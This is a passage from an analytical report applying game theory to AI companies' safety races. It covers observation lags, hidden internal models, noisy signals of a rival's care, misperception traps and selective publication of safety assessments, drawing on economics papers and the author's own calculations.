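A good outcome is also possible when news is slow. If each firm is certain that the other will stop today, both can stop today without any news. Below the critical rate, this equilibrium exists alongside the one in which both race forever.

### Each would rather be second

When news arrives faster than the critical rate, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by stopping. But each would gain more if the other stopped first. At a mean lag of 2, the firm that stops first gets 3.24, while its rival gets 5.45 by racing until it learns of the stop. Unless the firms have settled on a common date for stopping, they can end up in a war of attrition, in which both lose more the longer neither stops.

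In Farrell and Saloner's model, firms also wait for each other, but they do so because neither knows the other's preferences. Here each firm knows the other's preferences and waits only because of the observation lag. The firm that stops second keeps developing until it learns that the first has stopped, so a longer lag increases its extra profit.

The war of attrition is therefore shorter when firms observe each other's conduct sooner. At a mean lag of 0.1, the second firm to stop gets 9.53 and the first gets 8.90, a difference of 0.63. Racing side by side reduces each firm's payoff by (λ − α + β)/r per unit of time, which is 7.5, so a firm that holds out for about 0.08 units has already lost as much as it could gain by stopping second (author's arithmetic). That gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag, but the loss per unit of time from racing together does not, so the expected delay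 has to fall with the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a version of this for a wider class of profits and hazards. If news arrives fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most of the same order as the mean lag in every equilibrium. Their general bound is conservative, since in this example it applies only when the mean lag is below about 0.05, although the firms are certain to stop eventually at any mean lag below 15 (author's arithmetic).

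### A rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm uncertain about the other's type. Each is independently either "rational", with the payoffs above, or "crazy", and never stops. The rational firm is what this report calls a committed type. The "crazy" firm need not be irrational, since a developer that saw no danger would also never stop. They express trust as the odds that the rival is committed, ℓ = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is.

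There are now two ways to end the race, and each needs its own level of trust.

One firm can stop first and hope that its rival will follow. If the rival is committed, this improves on racing by F − R. If the rival never stops, the firm loses R − U, which is 0.436 in the example. Going first pays when

ℓ ≥ (R − U)/(F − R).

Alternatively, both firms can stop on the same date. The temptation is then to race on and stop only when news confirms that the rival has stopped. If the rival really has stopped, waiting for the news costs 1/r − W, because the firm runs a needless risk in the meantime. If the rival never stops, waiting saves the firm the same 0.436. So stopping together holds when

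ℓ ≥ (R − U)/(1/r − W).

When the mean lag is 4, stopping together needs odds of 0.074, or 6.9% trust, and stopping first needs odds of 0.431, or 30.1% trust (author's arithmetic). These thresholds create three zones. Below 6.9% trust, neither requirement is met. Between 6.9% and 30.1%, only the requirement for stopping together is met, and above 30.1%, both are.

Below 6.9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms happen to be committed.

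Between 6.9% and 30.1%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria for two committed firms. Neither firm will end a race by stopping first, because its rival is too likely to ignore the stop. This is the assurance problem from the beginning of the report, with a delay before each firm observes the other's conduct.

Above 30.1% trust, racing for ever is not an equilibrium, though two committed firms may still fail to stop. The chance that both race for ever is at most the square of a ratio, the odds at the stop-first threshold divided by the actual odds. If a committed firm's chance of holding out for ever exceeded this ratio, its rival would gain by stopping, and the first firm would stop too once it learned of this. The limit on both racing for ever is 19% at 50% trust and about 1% at 80% (author's arithmetic).

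All these levels are far below the 50% that a first mover needed in the shared example, because the 0.436 that a firm risks by stopping first is small compared with the value of a safe future, which is 10.

### When faster news does harm

Observing safety conduct earlier has opposite effects on the two thresholds. It makes stopping first safer, because a committed rival responds sooner. But it also reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation, which undermines an agreement to stop together.

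The conflict is clearest at odds of 0.09, when each firm's trust in the other is about 8.3%. The author calculated the trust levels below from the paper's formulas.

| News rate ω | Mean lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Only racing for ever |
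| 2 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first pays, so racing for ever is not an equilibrium |

If stops are observed at a rate of 0.25, a firm that waits to confirm a committed rival's stop loses 5.88. Weighted by the odds of 0.09 that the rival is committed, this loss is 0.53, more than the 0.436 that waiting saves if the rival never stops, so both firms can stop. At a rate of 0.5, the loss falls to 4.55, or 0.41 when weighted, so each firm prefers to wait until it observes the other's stop. But if both wait, there is no stop to observe. Neither firm will stop first, because that would gain it 0.09 × 2.07, or 0.19, for the same risk of 0.436.

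At a rate of 2, going first is now worthwhile, because it brings 0.09 × 5.09, or 0.46 (author's arithmetic). Stopping together has not become workable again, however, because a firm now loses less than ever by waiting for confirmation. It can work for one firm to stop while the other waits for the news and then follows. The limit on perpetual racing between two committed firms is also weak at this rate, at 90%, but it falls to 39% at a mean lag of 0.1 and to 30% with instant news (author's arithmetic). These are upper limits for the worst equilibrium, not forecasts.

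Fudenberg and Koh put the two turning points at rates of about 0.43 and 1.79. At this level of trust, a mean lag between about 0.6 and 2.3 is therefore worse than a shorter or longer one.

The shared example behaves in the same way once the payoffs build up over a year. Suppose each developer has 75% trust in the other, and that a rival that is not committed races all year. A committed developer can be careful from the start, or it can race unless it hears that its rival is careful. Racing until it hears gives it 4 − d against a careful rival, so it loses only d by waiting. Against a rival that races all year, it gets 2 instead of nothing. Both developers are therefore willing to start together only if

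qd ≥ 2(1 − q).

If trust between the two developers is 75%, they can start together with a nine-month lag, which requires 73%. At the same level of trust, both race with a six-month lag, because starting together requires 80% and going first requires certainty. With a three-month lag, going first requires 67%, so one can lead and the other will follow (author's arithmetic).

The reversal affects only an agreement to stop on the same day, so it does not mean that developers should keep their pauses quiet. When trust is low, such an agreement is fragile however fast news travels. The reversal also makes little difference to the outcome in the paper's own example. At odds of 0.09, the chance that both firms are committed is 0.7%. If either firm never stops, disaster is eventually certain, so it happens more than 99% of the time whatever the committed firms do (author's arithmetic).

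The effect can also occur at higher levels of trust. Suppose instead that the yearly discount rate and hazard are both 10%, and that a firm's profits rise by 9% a year with its own work and fall by 5% a year with its rival's. The reversal then occurs at trust levels between about 78% and 87%, where two committed firms are quite likely to meet. But it also requires news to arrive very slowly. At 83% trust, racing is the only equilibrium when the mean lag is between 4.9 and 8.9 years. With a mean lag of six months, going first requires only 42% trust, while stopping together requires 98% (author's arithmetic).

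If AI companies learn of each other's pauses within months, staggered pauses do better than simultaneous ones in this version of the model. When two companies have promised to stop on the same day, each can wait a few months to check whether its rival has stopped, and lose little by waiting. If the pauses are staggered, the company assigned to stop second has nothing to check until the first has stopped.

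### What the lag results depend on

Faster news does harm in this model largely because a firm can't restart after it stops. A firm that stops when its rival never does therefore loses R − U. If it could resume work after concluding that its rival was still racing, better information would reduce this loss and make stopping together less risky. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting in this model to future work.

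They also assume that the danger ends when both firms stop. If a constant danger persisted after development ended, as it might with systems already running, stopping would make nobody safer, and each firm would do better to keep developing, however quickly it heard about its rival. Conversely, the danger might depend on how many firms are racing. If one racing firm creates a hazard of 0.6 and two create a hazard of 1, the first firm to stop reduces the danger before anybody hears of it, and at a mean lag of 2 the trust needed to go first drops from 17% to 4% (author's arithmetic). Fudenberg and Koh analyse both kinds of risk in an appendix, but only with instant news.

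Both firms have the same payoffs in the model. If their payoffs differed, so would the longest mean lag at which each would go first when sure of its rival. With the other illustrative values unchanged, this lag is about 32 units for a firm whose own work raises its profits at a rate of 0.3, and about 6 units for one whose work raises them at 0.8 (author's arithmetic). So when safety conduct is observed late, the firm with less to gain from its next system is more likely to go first.

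Because there are only two firms, one piece of news is enough to end the race. A company with three rivals has to wait until all of them have heard. If the news reaches each rival independently and at the same rate, the mean wait is 1.8 times as long as with one rival (author's arithmetic).

The developers also agree on the size of the hazard. A rival that put it at 0.4 instead of 1, below its gain of 0.5 from further work, would keep developing after hearing that the other developer had stopped, just like the type that never stops. An apparent problem of trust may therefore be a disagreement about danger, which faster news of a rival's stop would not settle.

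The parameters are again only illustrative, and the main example breaks one of the paper's stated conditions, that r should exceed α − β, because r is 0.1 and α − β is 0.25. The values above remain finite because λ is greater than α, so the thresholds still follow from the formulas. But a result that depends on whether trust is 8% or 9% should be read as an example of what is possible rather than an estimate of where AI companies stand.

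### Models kept inside the company

A developer usually wants its rivals to know when it pauses, but one that breaks a promise to slow down has reason to hide it, and can do so by keeping its new models to itself. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyse the delay before rivals observe such a breach, using the model where firms can change speed at any time and a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g.

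Each firm's new capabilities stay internal for a fixed time L, and they earn profits and create danger only once they become public. The two firms start level, both having kept pace with safety. Each continues to do so until it sees that its rival has sped up, and it races from then on.

A firm that secretly goes to full speed therefore has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), and because its rival can go no faster than it does, the lead is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh write the value of cheating as B(L), the payoff from racing against a rival that keeps to the safe pace for L units and then races for ever:

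B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

Here Λ(s) is the total exposure to disaster built up by racing for a time s. The first integral covers the period in which the rival suspects nothing, and the second covers the open race that follows, with the factor in front representing the lead. Keeping to the safe pace for ever is worth P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)). In the middle range of hazards, the longest lag at which the firms can sustain the safe pace is the one that makes these equal:

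B(L) = P(0).

Take the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. The safe pace is again worth 0.4. Since Λ(s) is now λs, the value of cheating simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L))/(1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)/(2 + λ).

If the rival found out immediately, cheating would be worth 1/(2 + λ). If it never found out, cheating would be worth 1/(1.5 + λ). The lag determines where between these two values the cheat ends up. Setting B(L) to 0.4 and solving gives

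L = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard λ | Cheating, if discovered at once | Cheating, if never discovered | Longest lag that sustains the safe pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

(All values in the table are the author's arithmetic from the paper's formula.)

The longest lag is greater when the hazard is higher because the cheat is exposed to the disaster too, and racing ahead of safety shortens the time it can expect to enjoy its lead. At a hazard of 0.6, the extra profit outweighs the risk after a short period of secrecy. At 0.9, even permanent secrecy would raise the cheat's payoff only from 0.400 to 0.417, so it needs a long period of secrecy to gain from cheating.

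At a hazard of 1, the upper of the two cutoffs in the model without a lag, the extra danger cancels the extra profit even if the rival never finds out, so each firm keeps to the safe pace without any threat from the other. Below 0.5, the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove both limits in general. They also find, using a weaker standard than subgame perfection, that mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Openness about internal models can therefore make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

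None of this makes it safer to hide dangerous technology. A higher hazard lowers a company's temptation to cheat only to the extent that the company expects to suffer from a disaster and agrees that one is likely. It also puts everyone else at greater risk while a breach lasts.

### From model time to months

The three lags, rescaled as before to a discount rate of 10% a year, are about 2.6, 8 and 18 years at hazards of 2%, 2.5% and 3% a year respectively (author's arithmetic). Given those figures, no plausible amount of secrecy about internal models would matter.

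The answer changes if the technology advances faster. Assume the discount rate is still 10% and a safe firm advances at half of full speed, but a firm's own work at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's lowers them at 45%. The longest lag that still allows restraint is then three and a half months at a hazard of 3% a year, 16 months at 5%, and nearly four years at 10% (author's arithmetic). A six-month gap between internal and public models would therefore prevent restraint at the 3% hazard but not at the other two. Whether secrecy matters depends heavily on the hazard, which companies dispute and nobody has measured.

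Doubts about the rival shorten the tolerable lag. Fudenberg and Koh assume in this model that both firms are willing to keep to the safe pace, but their formulas can be extended to a rival that might race from the start whatever happens. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are sure of each other can tolerate a lag of 0.61. With a lag of 0.3, a firm has to be 77% sure of its rival before it keeps to the safe pace. With a lag of 0.1 it has to be 42% sure, and with a lag of 0.01 only 6% (author's arithmetic).

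Here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, it always helps to learn sooner how a rival is behaving. A firm that finds its rival racing can speed up again, so the sooner it finds out, the less it loses by having trusted that rival. If the firm itself races while it waits for confirmation, its rival will see this and abandon the safe pace. The case for prompt disclosure is therefore stronger for developers that can restart their work than the zones in *Racing to Ruin* suggest.

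### How long the real gap is

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress before it releases a model. An outside evaluator who worked inside the company and tracked its research could shorten or eliminate the lag. In their model, this benefits the company being watched because its rival has less reason to suspect it and can keep to the safe pace.

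As evidence that companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, they cite a May 2026 report by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that assesses risks from AI models. They do not say how long the gap is, so we cannot tell from their result whether it exceeds the longest tolerable lag.

The lag can differ from the time between an AI system's first internal use and its release. Rivals may learn of the system before release, from an announcement or from staff who change jobs, which shortens the lag. But if they learn only that the system exists, and not how capable it is, the lag as the theoretical model defines it has not ended.

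The METR report is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks (risks from AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in agents that companies use internally. Such internal use conflicts with the assumption that hidden models bring neither profit nor danger until release. A company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research gains immediately, which makes cheating more attractive than B(L) implies. If the model is dangerous before release, the company also faces the risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but its rival then faces a danger it cannot see. The lags above could therefore be too long or too short, depending on which effect is larger.

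The starting point may be harder to satisfy than any of these assumptions. Both firms begin level, and each knows this because it knows the other has kept to the safe pace for at least the length of the lag. Real companies that agreed to slow down tomorrow would each have unreleased models whose strength the other did not know. Until those models became public, neither company could tell whether a strong new release from its rival broke the agreement or had been finished before the agreement began.

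## When safety conduct is observed with error

News of a rival's conduct can be wrong even when it arrives immediately. If A delays a release because its model is weak or it is short of chips, B may mistake the delay for caution. B may also miss A's caution if A tests thoroughly and still releases on schedule.

In one well-known example, even a small chance of error in observation removes the whole advantage of moving first.

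### Bagwell's example

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether a first mover still benefits from committing if the second mover sees its choice imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs for Bagwell's example. Each player chooses S or C, and each cell shows the first mover's payoff, then the second mover's.

| | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
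|---|---|---|
| **First mover plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **First mover plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the second mover does, the first mover gets 1 more from C than from S, and the second mover always does best by matching the first. If they choose simultaneously, both play C and get 4. If the second mover sees the first mover's choice, the first mover can get 5 by playing S, because the second mover will match it.

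Suppose the second mover sees a signal that is right 99% of the time. If the second mover is sure that the first mover plays S, it will treat a C signal as an error and still play S. But then the first mover would do better to play C and get 6, so the second mover cannot be right to expect S. If the second mover is instead sure that the first mover plays C, it will treat an S signal as an error and play C, and the first mover can do no better than C. Both playing C is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The same argument works if the signal is right 99.99% of the time.

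### Replies to Bagwell

The argument changes if players can randomise. In one equilibrium, the first mover plays S 99% of the time and C 1%. A C signal is then as likely to be true as false, so the second mover has a reason to take it into account. It plays S after every S signal and after about 49% of C signals, which is just enough to make the first mover indifferent between S and C. The first mover gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5 (author's arithmetic). Turocy's calculations show that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

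Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, prove that the game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium whose outcome is close to the outcome without noise when the noise is small. They also propose a theory of how players choose between equilibria, which selects this one.

That choice is disputed. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that the theory rejects an equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating and selects one in which players are merely indifferent. Oechssler and Schlag (2000) found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they considered led to both players choosing C. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, report that finding but believe commitment usually keeps its value.

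Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the analysis to more players and find that even the slightest noise can eliminate a subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But if the payoffs contain no special coincidences, such as exact ties, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

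### Noise in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as his. The first mover earned 4.80 German marks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. They assigned 40 students to each of three groups, in which the signal was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

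In the groups with noise, first movers wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the message on the outside would be true. Second movers read the message, made their choice, and then opened the envelope to see the first mover's actual choice.

| Chance of a wrong signal | First movers playing S in the first round | In the last round |
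|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, separate ten-round session | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At first, a 10% error rate discouraged first movers from committing themselves, but the effect faded with experience. Second movers who received an S signal in the noisy games played C in only 16 of 212 cases, although Bagwell's equilibrium would have them play C every time. They mostly believed the signal, and first movers learned to rely on this. (Huck and Müller put the slight decline in the group without noise down to boredom.)

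The results fit van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium better than Bagwell's, but they are not a sharp test of it. The equilibrium precisely predicts how second movers respond to a C signal, but few received one once most first movers were playing S. The students also knew the error rate and learned the first mover's actual move after every round, whereas an AI company that misreads a rival's delay may not find out for years, if ever.

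### Why mutual racing returns

Bagwell's first mover has the motives of a racing type, because it prefers C whatever its rival does and plays S only so that its rival will follow. Noise therefore has the same effect on a racing-type A that moves before a committed B. If B expected A to be careful and treated any sign of racing as an error, A would race and get 5 instead of 4. If signals are wrong 10% of the time in each direction, then in the equilibrium closest to the outcome without noise, A is careful 95% of the time and B stays careful after 57% of the signs of racing (author's arithmetic).

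A committed A, by contrast, gets only 3 by racing against a careful B, so it stays careful even if B ignores the signal. Mutual care between committed developers therefore remains an equilibrium however noisy the signal is, because it was already an equilibrium when they chose simultaneously.

Mutual racing was also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and it is one again when B observes A's choice with error. If B is sure that A will race, it treats any sign of care as an error and races too. A expects this, so it races, and B's belief is correct. Subgame perfection ruled this out when B could see A's choice. It no longer does, because it restricts B's plan only at points where B knows what A has done. According to Huck and Müller's summary of a further result by Güth and colleagues, any outcome of the simultaneous game in which the leaders do not randomise remains an equilibrium outcome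 when followers observe them with error.

Noise can bring mutual racing back only if racing sometimes looks like care. In the one-shot game of Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the only possible error is mistaking care for racing, so a sign of care proves that the developer took care. Noise therefore does not bring mutual racing back in that game if A trusts B enough.

The students' behaviour suggests that people would not dismiss signs of care as readily as the racing equilibrium requires. But the students lost less by believing a false signal than B does in the shared example. A student who wrongly matched an apparent S earned 3.20 marks instead of 4.80, and playing S made sense when the chance that the first mover had played it was at least 50%. In the shared example, B gets nothing instead of 2 if it follows a false sign of care, and following makes sense only if B is at least 2/3 sure that A has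 been careful (author's arithmetic).

### How doubt about types restores the signal

In the racing equilibrium, B ignores the signal because it already knows what A will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that such certainty is seldom realistic. They measure the value of information to a second mover by comparing its payoff when it can see the first move with its payoff when it cannot, while the first mover doesn't know which is the case. The information has no value if the second mover is certain of the first mover's choice. But if the second mover has even slight doubts about the first mover's preferences, beliefs or rationality, the information may be valuable, and the first mover may again gain by influencing what the second mover sees.

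Slight doubt is not always enough in the assurance game. Suppose that a share s of first movers are always-careful types and that all the others race. The signal is wrong with probability ε in either direction. B sees a sign of care from a careful A with probability s(1 − ε), and from a racing A with probability (1 − s)ε. To be 2/3 sure that A has been careful, B needs the first of these to be at least twice the second:

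s(1 − ε) ≥ 2(1 − s)ε,

or

s/(1 − s) ≥ 2ε/(1 − ε).

| Chance of error ε | Share of always-careful first movers needed | B's belief that A was careful, after a sign of care, if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 96% |
| 5% | 10% | 83% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |

(All values in the table are the author's arithmetic.)

If a fifth of first movers are always careful, B therefore follows a sign of care that is wrong 10% of the time but ignores one that is wrong 20% of the time. At the 10% error rate, because B follows the sign, a committed A that is sure B is also committed gets 3.6 on average by being careful and 2.1 by racing. It therefore no longer races, and the racing equilibrium disappears. If A is unsure of B's type, it must believe B is at least 57% likely to be committed for care to be worthwhile (author's arithmetic). Always-careful developers thus make it worthwhile for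 other first movers to be careful, because a rival can no longer assume that a sign of care is a mistake.

B also has to find it worthwhile to look at the signal. If s = 20%, the error rate is 10% and the other first movers race, seeing the signal raises B's expected payoff only from 2.20 to 2.22. B would therefore give up at most 0.02 to see it, compared with 0.20 for a signal that was always right (author's arithmetic). Várdy (2004), whose work Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer discuss, found that even the smallest cost of looking removes the first mover's advantage in every equilibrium where no player randomises. In a later experiment by Morgan and Várdy, first movers kept the advantage when the cost of looking was small but lost it when the cost was large.

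*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) studies noisy signals from a first mover that has private information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that this information does not directly affect the second mover's payoff. Different types of first mover can still choose different actions, so the second mover learns something from the signal. When the noise is small, every equilibrium outcome is close to the noiseless outcome, except perhaps over a range in which different types pool.

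Pooling also sustains racing in the shared example, so doubt helps only if B thinks some types would be careful even if nobody followed them.

Adolph and Wolfstetter's model shows what can happen without such a type. A company with a monopoly in several markets faces a possible new competitor in each. It would like to deter them by committing to a price war, but they observe its plan with a small chance of error and don't know whether it can commit at all. In the model, the company never commits to fight, and competitors enter every market. The competitors are uncertain only about the company's ability to commit, and a company that can commit still chooses its plan to suit its own interests. Earlier models had assumed that some companies simply would fight, and those companies did deter entry.

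A rival's confidence that an AI company can bind itself therefore does not replace a belief that the company might be careful regardless of what others do. If everyone knows that developers take care only when they expect others to follow, there are no always-careful types, s is zero, and rivals may ignore even a very accurate signal of care.

### Reading a delayed release

So far, both kinds of error have been equally common, but they do not matter equally. Let e be the chance that a racing developer looks careful, and m the chance that a careful one looks as if it is racing. The condition for B to follow a sign of care becomes

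s/(1 − s) ≥ 2e/(1 − m).

If careful developers show a sign only half the time but racing developers show it 1% of the time, B follows the sign even if only 4% of first movers are always careful. If careful developers fail to show it 10% of the time and racing developers show it 10% of the time, B follows it only if at least 18% of first movers are always careful (author's arithmetic). A good sign of care is therefore one that racing developers rarely show by accident, even if careful developers often fail to show it.

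Delays do badly by this standard, because racing developers have many reasons to be late. Suppose that careful developers delay 90% of their releases and racing developers delay 30%, half of these because the model is weak and half because they are short of chips. B would then follow a delay only if it believed that at least 40% of first movers are always careful. If B could recognise and disregard the delays caused by chip shortages, 25% would be enough (author's arithmetic). Learning how many chips a rival has may therefore help a developer judge that rival's safety conduct.

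B can also look for a second sign. If B uses two signs that are each wrong 20% of the time, with independent errors, only 11% of first movers need to be always careful, which is less than with one sign that is wrong 10% of the time (author's arithmetic). But the errors may not be independent. A weak model can delay a release and give the company time for tests it would otherwise have skipped, so both signs would appear even though the company had not chosen to be careful. Similarly, three product delays caused by the same chip shortage are no better evidence of caution than one delay.

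When B generally expects A to be careful, the more important question is how B reacts to an apparent sign of racing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, crediting Fearon (2020), note that moderately unreliable signals can be worse than very unreliable ones. Suppose B is 80% sure A has been careful, A is sure B is committed, and B sometimes mistakes care for racing but never racing for care. If B misreads care 40% of the time, it still takes a sign of racing seriously, so it races against a careful A 40% of the time. If it misreads care 60% of the time, it can be careful whatever it sees, because a sign of racing is no longer convincing (author's arithmetic). A slightly better signal could therefore make B more hostile, because B would find a mistaken sign of racing more convincing.

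Nobody has measured these error rates for AI companies. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say the chance of misperception is poorly understood even for states and ethnic groups, which scholars have studied for much longer. They speculate that misperception is more likely between groups that share little history or culture, and where actions are harder to observe, as in covert or cyber operations.

### Misreading over many rounds

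A single mistake may matter more if developers keep reacting to each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this by repeating their sequential game, with the two sides taking turns to go first. As in their one-shot game, a bad type is always aggressive, and only peaceful moves are misread. Types never change, and each side cares only about its payoff in the current round. They distinguish misperception, an error in reading the other side's action, from misunderstanding, which includes not knowing how the other side has read one's own action.

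Two committed developers, A and B, face the payoffs of the shared example, with a 10% chance that care looks like racing. Each starts out 80% sure that the other is committed, and needs to be at least 56% sure to be careful when it goes first. In the first round A is careful, but B misreads this as racing. B is then only 29% sure that A is committed, so it races when its turn comes to go first (author's arithmetic from the chapter's formulas).

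What happens next depends on whether A knows that B misread its move. If misperceptions are public, A sees the error and understands that even a committed B would now race, so its trust in B stays at 80% and it is careful again the next time it goes first. B has a 90% chance of reading this move correctly. If it does, B becomes certain that A is committed, since the bad type is never careful, and B starts being careful too. If B misreads A again, A can try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in this version, two well-meaning sides are certain to settle on cooperation eventually.

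If misperceptions are private, A sees only that B seems to have raced. B may be a bad type, it may have misread A in the first round, or A may be misreading B now. A's trust falls to 43%, which is too low for it to be careful first, so it races. B expected this and keeps racing. One error in the first round has left two committed developers racing permanently (author's arithmetic from the chapter's formulas). Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap.

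Reducing the error rate makes a trap less likely to start but harder to escape. If B misreads care only 1% of the time, a first-round error is a tenth as likely. But if one happens, A's trust in B falls to 7% instead of 43%, because B's racing is much less likely to have an innocent explanation (author's arithmetic).

AI companies are probably closer to the private case, since a company's judgement of a rival's safety work is usually confidential. B could tell A that it thought a chip shortage had caused the delay. But a racing B could say the same thing as an excuse, so A would need evidence of what B had really believed.

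In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's third version, misperceptions are again private, but each side remembers only the last signal it saw of the other side moving first. It knows that the two are in conflict but not how the conflict started. As rounds pass, it becomes more likely that a misreading has occurred at some point, so the conflict is weaker evidence of the rival's type. With the same 10% error rate, a developer that finds itself in a race after four rounds is 58% sure that its rival is committed, just above the 56% it needs to try care again, so it does so in the fifth round. The developers repeat this every four rounds, and fall back into racing whenever one of them misreads the other.

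Better information helps little here. At a 10% error rate, the developers fail to achieve mutual care in 23% of rounds. Reducing errors to 1% lowers that share only to 14%, because the developers then wait 30 rounds between fresh starts. The share approaches 13% as errors become rarer still (author's arithmetic from the chapter's formulas). Kydd found that conflicts between two well-meaning sides should make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this result for his one-shot game but show that it need not hold when sides with short memories meet repeatedly.

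They illustrate such cycles with the Liberal and Conservative parties of Colombia, which alternated between war and peace from the 1850s. The parties signed a power-sharing agreement in 1957, during the civil war that had begun in 1948. Hard-line leaders negotiated it, which suggests that softer preferences were not the reason for the peace. The history fits the model, though it does not show that misreading caused each war.

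The trap may be less permanent than the model suggests, because the model assumes that each side cares only about the current round. In the example with a 10% error rate, A is 43% sure that B is committed when A stops taking care. Taking care once more would lower A's expected payoff in that round by about 0.45, with a 39% chance of reaching a committed B that reads the move correctly (author's arithmetic). A developer that expected many more rounds might well accept that loss, because success could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 in most of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky exclude this kind of experimenting to keep their analysis simple.

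## When developers control what is shown and what is checked

In the examples of error so far, what B saw depended on chance. In practice, a developer chooses which of its test results to publish, and its rival chooses how hard to check them.

### Publishing the best result

Suppose a safety assessment always gives a careful developer a clean report, and gives a racing one a clean report 10% of the time. B believes that 20% of first movers have been careful. If every developer takes the assessment once and publishes the result, a clean report raises B's belief that the first mover was careful to 71%, just above the 2/3 B needs to be careful too.

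Now let a racing developer run five independent assessments and publish only the best. All five catch it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it has a clean report to show the other 41% of the time. After seeing a clean report, B's belief that A has been careful is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.41) ≈ 0.38,

and B races.

| Assessments a racing developer can run | Chance that it has a clean one to show | B's belief after a clean report |
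|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 71% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 22% |

(All values in the table are the author's arithmetic.)

One extra attempt at an assessment is enough to make the signal unreliable. Every figure in the report may be correct, but B can't see how many assessments were run or how many failures were left out. B therefore has to allow for the number of assessments that a racing developer might have run. This hurts careful developers too, even those that ran a single assessment and passed.

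The same five assessments would be nearly conclusive if A had to publish them all, because a racing developer would pass all five only once in 100,000 attempts (author's arithmetic). A careful developer therefore has a reason to name its assessments in advance and have someone else keep the list.

Whether a clean report is informative also depends on what each attempt costs. If B believed clean reports, having one would raise the payoff of a developer that had raced from 2 to 5, a gain of 3. Each of its attempts succeeds one time in ten, so an attempt is worth 0.3. If an attempt costs less than that, the developer keeps trying until it passes, so B learns nothing about conduct from a clean report and its belief stays at 20%. If an attempt costs more than 0.3, a developer that has raced doesn't try at all, while a careful one, which is certain to pass, would pay up to 4 to avoid being careful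 alone (author's arithmetic). An expensive assessment can therefore distinguish careful developers from racing ones when a plain payment can't, because a racing developer would usually pay for the assessment and fail it.

Rosenstock uses the word "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. She also cautions against assuming that misleading signals are deliberate, because signals can drift from what their senders intend. For example, companies might publish whichever tests their engineers happen to run, and customers might favour the companies with flattering results. B would then have to discount the surviving reports as heavily as if someone had set out to deceive it.

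### What silence means

Withholding evidence can also reveal a developer's poor safety record. Suppose each developer has a safety record scored from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. It can show the record or hide it, but cannot forge it, and B judges a silent developer by the average score of those that stay silent. If everyone hid their records, that average would be 50, so developers with scores above 50 would do better to show them. The average among the rest would then be 25, so those above 25 would show theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with a score of 0 have nothing to gain by showing their records, so B assumes that a silent developer has the worst possible score.

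The argument holds only if B is sure that A has a record to show. If half of all developers have no record for innocent reasons, silence is less suspicious, and developers that score below about 41 can stay silent and pass for developers without a record. Even if only one developer in ten has no record, those that score below about 24 can still do this (author's arithmetic).

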